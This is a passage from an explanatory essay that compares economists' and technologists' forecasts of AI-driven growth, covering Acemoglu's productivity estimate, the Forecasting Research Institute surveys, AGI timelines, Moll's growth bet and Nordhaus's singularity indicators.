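Acemoglu's estimate uses a standard result called Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by roughly the saving on those tasks multiplied by their share of total costs. He estimates that AI can affect 20 percent of US tasks, that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, and that each one will then need 27 percent less labor cost. Labor makes up about 57 percent of the cost of the tasks, so

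0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

or 0.71 percent over ten years. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53 percent because the early evidence came from tasks that AI can learn easily, whereas much of the remaining work depends on context.

The next table changes his inputs one at a time, in the direction of a fast takeoff, and keeps the earlier changes at each step.

| Assumption | Total gain | Growth added per year |
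|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Firms automate all the tasks AI can affect, not 23% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| AI can affect 50% of tasks, not 20% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Each task needs 90% less labor cost, not 27% | 26% | 2.3% |
| All this takes three years, not ten | 26% | 7.9% |

The share of tasks worth automating makes the largest difference, raising the total gain more than fourfold. It is also one of the weakest inputs. The 23 percent comes from a 2024 study of where a firm would save money by replacing human eyesight with computer vision, which is weak evidence about an AI agent that writes contracts. The IMF and Penn Wharton estimates use the same figure, so three of the lowest forecasts in Cunningham's table depend on it.

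Even with every input changed, the formula gives growth of 8 percent a year, not 30. It is an approximation that works for small savings but understates the gains from large ones. If costs fall by 26 percent and all displaced workers find other jobs, the same resources can produce 35 percent more, or about 10 percent more each year over three years. Growth of 30 percent would require things the formula leaves out, such as robots, much more capital or much faster research.

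The formula also leaves out new products. The economist Tyler Cowen objects in Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* that the gains look small because Acemoglu assumes AI won't do anything new. Leam (2026) makes a related complaint in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, that nearly all economic studies of AI, including optimistic ones, estimate how much more people could produce without examining what anyone would want the extra output for.

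Acemoglu could reply that he was forecasting what firms would do by 2034, and that they have been slow to adopt AI. In August he told Fortune (2026) that AI still needs "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. Someone who expects a three-year takeoff can accept his formula but reject all of his inputs.

### Growth forecasts if AI progress is rapid

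*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates people's views about AI from their views about the economy by telling them to assume a given level of AI. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. They took eight hours on average to complete it.

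Respondents forecast US growth under three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers and can assist in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The rapid scenario is in some ways more demanding than Davidson's 100%-AI, which doesn't require robots. Economists gave it a 14 percent chance on average, and superforecasters 13 percent.

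| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are of little use for judging a takeoff, because the rapid scenario describes 2030 and the economy would have had almost no time to respond. For the later period, economists were asked to assume that machines did most work better than people and had had at least 15 years to spread. They still expected growth of only 3.5 percent, less than the US averaged from 1951 to 1973. The typical economist gave a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent, and the typical AI expert gave a 10 percent chance of growth above 9.3 percent.

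Economists expected a larger effect on work. In the rapid scenario, they forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million of the lost jobs to AI. But the economists put unemployment in 2030 at 6 percent, half the rate in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. They seem to have expected people to leave the labor force rather than keep looking for jobs.

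According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, economists expected modest growth because of slow adoption and construction, aging populations, and trade wars. Some noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The respondents with the highest forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

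The survey by Karger and colleagues has weaknesses. They contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, only two of whom came from their list of well-known economists. They also showed respondents charts of past growth, which may have kept the answers close to past rates.

### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham argues that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues find the opposite in economists' growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029. Disagreement about the likelihood of each level of AI progress accounts for only 0.3 percent of the variation in those forecasts, while disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to growth accounts for 16 percent. Nearly all of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty.

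The first number is so small partly because hardly anyone in the sample thought rapid AI progress would change growth much. Suppose an economist expects 3.3 percent growth with rapid AI and 2.4 percent without it. The middle half of economists put the probability of rapid AI between about 7 and 20 percent. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top would raise her growth forecast by only 0.1 percentage points. If she thought rapid AI meant 30 percent growth, the same change would raise her forecast by 3.6 points. So the survey is good evidence about why economists disagree with one another, but weaker evidence about why they disagree with Aschenbrenner.

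Faster AI progress alone won't lead economists to change their forecasts much. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of a separate panel surveyed in February 2026. That panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were nearly the same.

### Dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks that panel when AGI will arrive. Its strict definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median respondent gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combining the two figures gives very roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

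The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, expects these developments much sooner. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by that December. This takeoff lasts nine months, though it starts with more capable AI than Davidson's does. In December 2025, the group revised its model and pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by about three years. In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If the best models could handle 16-hour tasks in spring 2026, then at that pace they could handle tasks that take a person a full working year in late 2028.

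Someone can consistently hold both views. An AI that writes software better than anyone might still be a mediocre negotiator or architect, and so fall short of the institute's definition of AGI. But if superhuman programmers lead to superintelligence within a year or so, as the AI Futures Project expects, definitions can't explain a gap of two decades. Davidson's even odds on a takeoff of less than three years cover only its length, so they are compatible with either forecast.

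### Why arguments don't settle it

Superforecasters and AI experts disagree about the chance of very fast economic growth, and trying to persuade one another did not bring them closer. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question asked for the probability that the world economy will grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster started at 5 percent and the median AI expert at 25 percent. Participants could win rewards for explaining their reasoning well and for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent, while the experts' was still 25 percent.

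The institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarize the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

The essay is by the skeptic in Asterisk's 2023 debate about explosive growth. He says both sides are still making the same arguments, and concludes that these are weak, so people fall back on what they already believed. Suppose a superforecaster who puts the chance of explosive growth at 2.5 percent and an expert who puts it at 25 percent both see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The superforecaster should move to about 5 percent and the expert to 40, which widens the gap in percentage points even though both responded to the evidence in the same way. Bringing the superforecaster up to 25 percent would take evidence 13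 times as likely if explosive growth is coming, and no economic model provides evidence nearly that strong.

Those starting beliefs depend on which part of history people treat as normal. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* reports a survey of leading growth economists who expected about 2 percent annual growth over the next century. Most gave a 90 percent range of 1 to 4 percent. A century and a half of data from rich countries would suggest the same. Technologists more often start from the last 10,000 years, during which growth accelerated enormously. Small adjustments to the economists' range could not produce a forecast like Paul Christiano's, which gives a 40 percent chance that by 2040 people or AI will have built a Dyson sphere, a swarm of machines that captures most of the sun's energy.

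People also differ in how far they trust a model outside the conditions that produced its data. Jones and Tonetti's equations give infinite income before 2060 under one set of assumptions and ordinary growth under another, so people who expect either outcome can find support in them. Even GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, although his model produces such growth with some reasonable inputs.

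Financial interest probably matters too, both for Anthropic and for Aschenbrenner, who runs a fund that invests in AI. Moll and Imas mention motivated reasoning as a possible cause of unrealistic expectations, but their main explanation is that people whose own work is changing quickly may assume the rest of the economy is changing just as fast.

Financial interest can't be the full explanation, because the AI experts in the 2026 survey expected the same growth for this decade as the economists did. People may also join or invest in AI companies because they already expect a takeoff. Economists have a blind spot too. In the Hindustan Times article, one prominent academic said he was shocked by how few of his colleagues had even tried to speak with Anthropic or OpenAI.

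### A bet on growth through 2033

Ben Moll has bet that real US GDP per head will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. In official data going back to 1929, it has grown faster than that only during the Second World War.

Moll could win even if AI transforms the economy. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, GDP grows 15.4 percent a year. With the population growing by half a percent, output per head would rise by 14.8 percent, just below the limit. Growth might still pick up after 2030, however. He would also win if AI could do all cognitive work by 2031 but firms took ten years to adopt it. His winning would therefore not be evidence against the three-year claim about capabilities, though his losing would be strong evidence for explosive growth.

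The terms of such bets are also a poor guide to what people believe. Anyone who bets on explosive growth expects to be much richer already when she is paid, so the money will matter less to her. She should therefore demand better odds than the probability she believes in implies.

### The statement both sides signed

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed "We Must Act Now", a statement coordinated by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn...* lists Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among them, along with Jeff Dean of Google, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Noam Brown of OpenAI. The signatories agreed that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could cause a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. They also agreed that economists, governments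 and technology companies should start preparing now.

Acemoglu could sign this without giving up his forecast, because the signatories agreed only that these things could happen, which a person can accept whether they put the chance at 5 percent or 90. The signatories gave no dates or growth rates and endorsed no policy. The Economist, quoted in Programmable Mutter's *The Acemoglu Wars Are All About AI*, asked who the "we" in the title was, and reported that even some signatories weren't entirely sure.

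Judging by the list of names, economists who expect modest gains consider a much larger change likely enough to prepare for. Cunningham, who also commented on the statement, compared the situation to driving in fog.

### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasters who expected slow progress in AI have a poor record. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. The superforecasters, who were further off, are also the group that thinks explosive growth least likely.

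Technologists have done worse when predicting how AI would change work. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still hiring them. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. More than a year later, the share was just over 80 percent at his own company, Anthropic, which is surely far ahead of most firms. He has also warned of 10 to 20 percent unemployment within five years, a forecast that runs to 2030. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has predicted that whole classes of jobs will disappear, said in July 2026 that he was "pretty sure" AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed so far.

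Growth has stayed near its trend, as economists expected. This is only limited evidence that they forecast well, since anyone who predicts no change will be right every year until something changes. Most of the relevant forecasts, including Acemoglu's, cover periods that haven't ended. Some economists are already less confident about jobs. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, quotes a New York Times report that they are "starting to take seriously" the chance of disruption.

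### Nordhaus's tests

Economic data might reveal a takeoff before the forecasters agree on one. In 2021, the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed six signs that an economy is approaching a *singularity*, a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly:

- Capital substitutes easily for labor (an elasticity of substitution above 1).
- Productivity growth rises.
- Capital's share of income rises.
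- The ratio of capital to output rises, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
- Computers and software make up a growing share of capital.
- More of the growth in productivity escapes the official statistics.

He concluded at the time that the singularity was not near.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows three of these signs and adds others, such as interest rates and energy use. It leaves out the first and last because they are hard to measure, and the capital-output ratio because a takeoff could push it either way. Companies might install a lot of equipment before it produced much, which would raise the ratio, but highly productive machines would later lower it.

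The tracker compares each indicator with the range one would expect if its level had stayed where it was in 2010, allowing for normal fluctuations. A reading in the top 20 percent of that range counts as mild evidence of a takeoff, and one in the top 5 percent as strong evidence. The readings in June 2026 were:

| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
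| Mild | Computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software relative to research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity and labor productivity; ten-year real interest rate; growth in energy use; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics, and for the industry where it is highest |

Five of the 12 indicators point toward a takeoff and none points against it, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Two or three would reach the top 20 percent by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. Both strong readings continue upward trends that began long before ChatGPT. The method counts such trends as evidence because it compares today's levels with those of 2010. The mild readings are what one would expect from a data-center boom, whether or not the data centers ever pay off.

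All three direct measures of growth in the tracker are neutral, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a takeoff. These measures would be slow to show one because the tracker uses one-year averages. If growth suddenly jumped from 2.5 to 10 percent, the average would reflect only about half the increase after six months.
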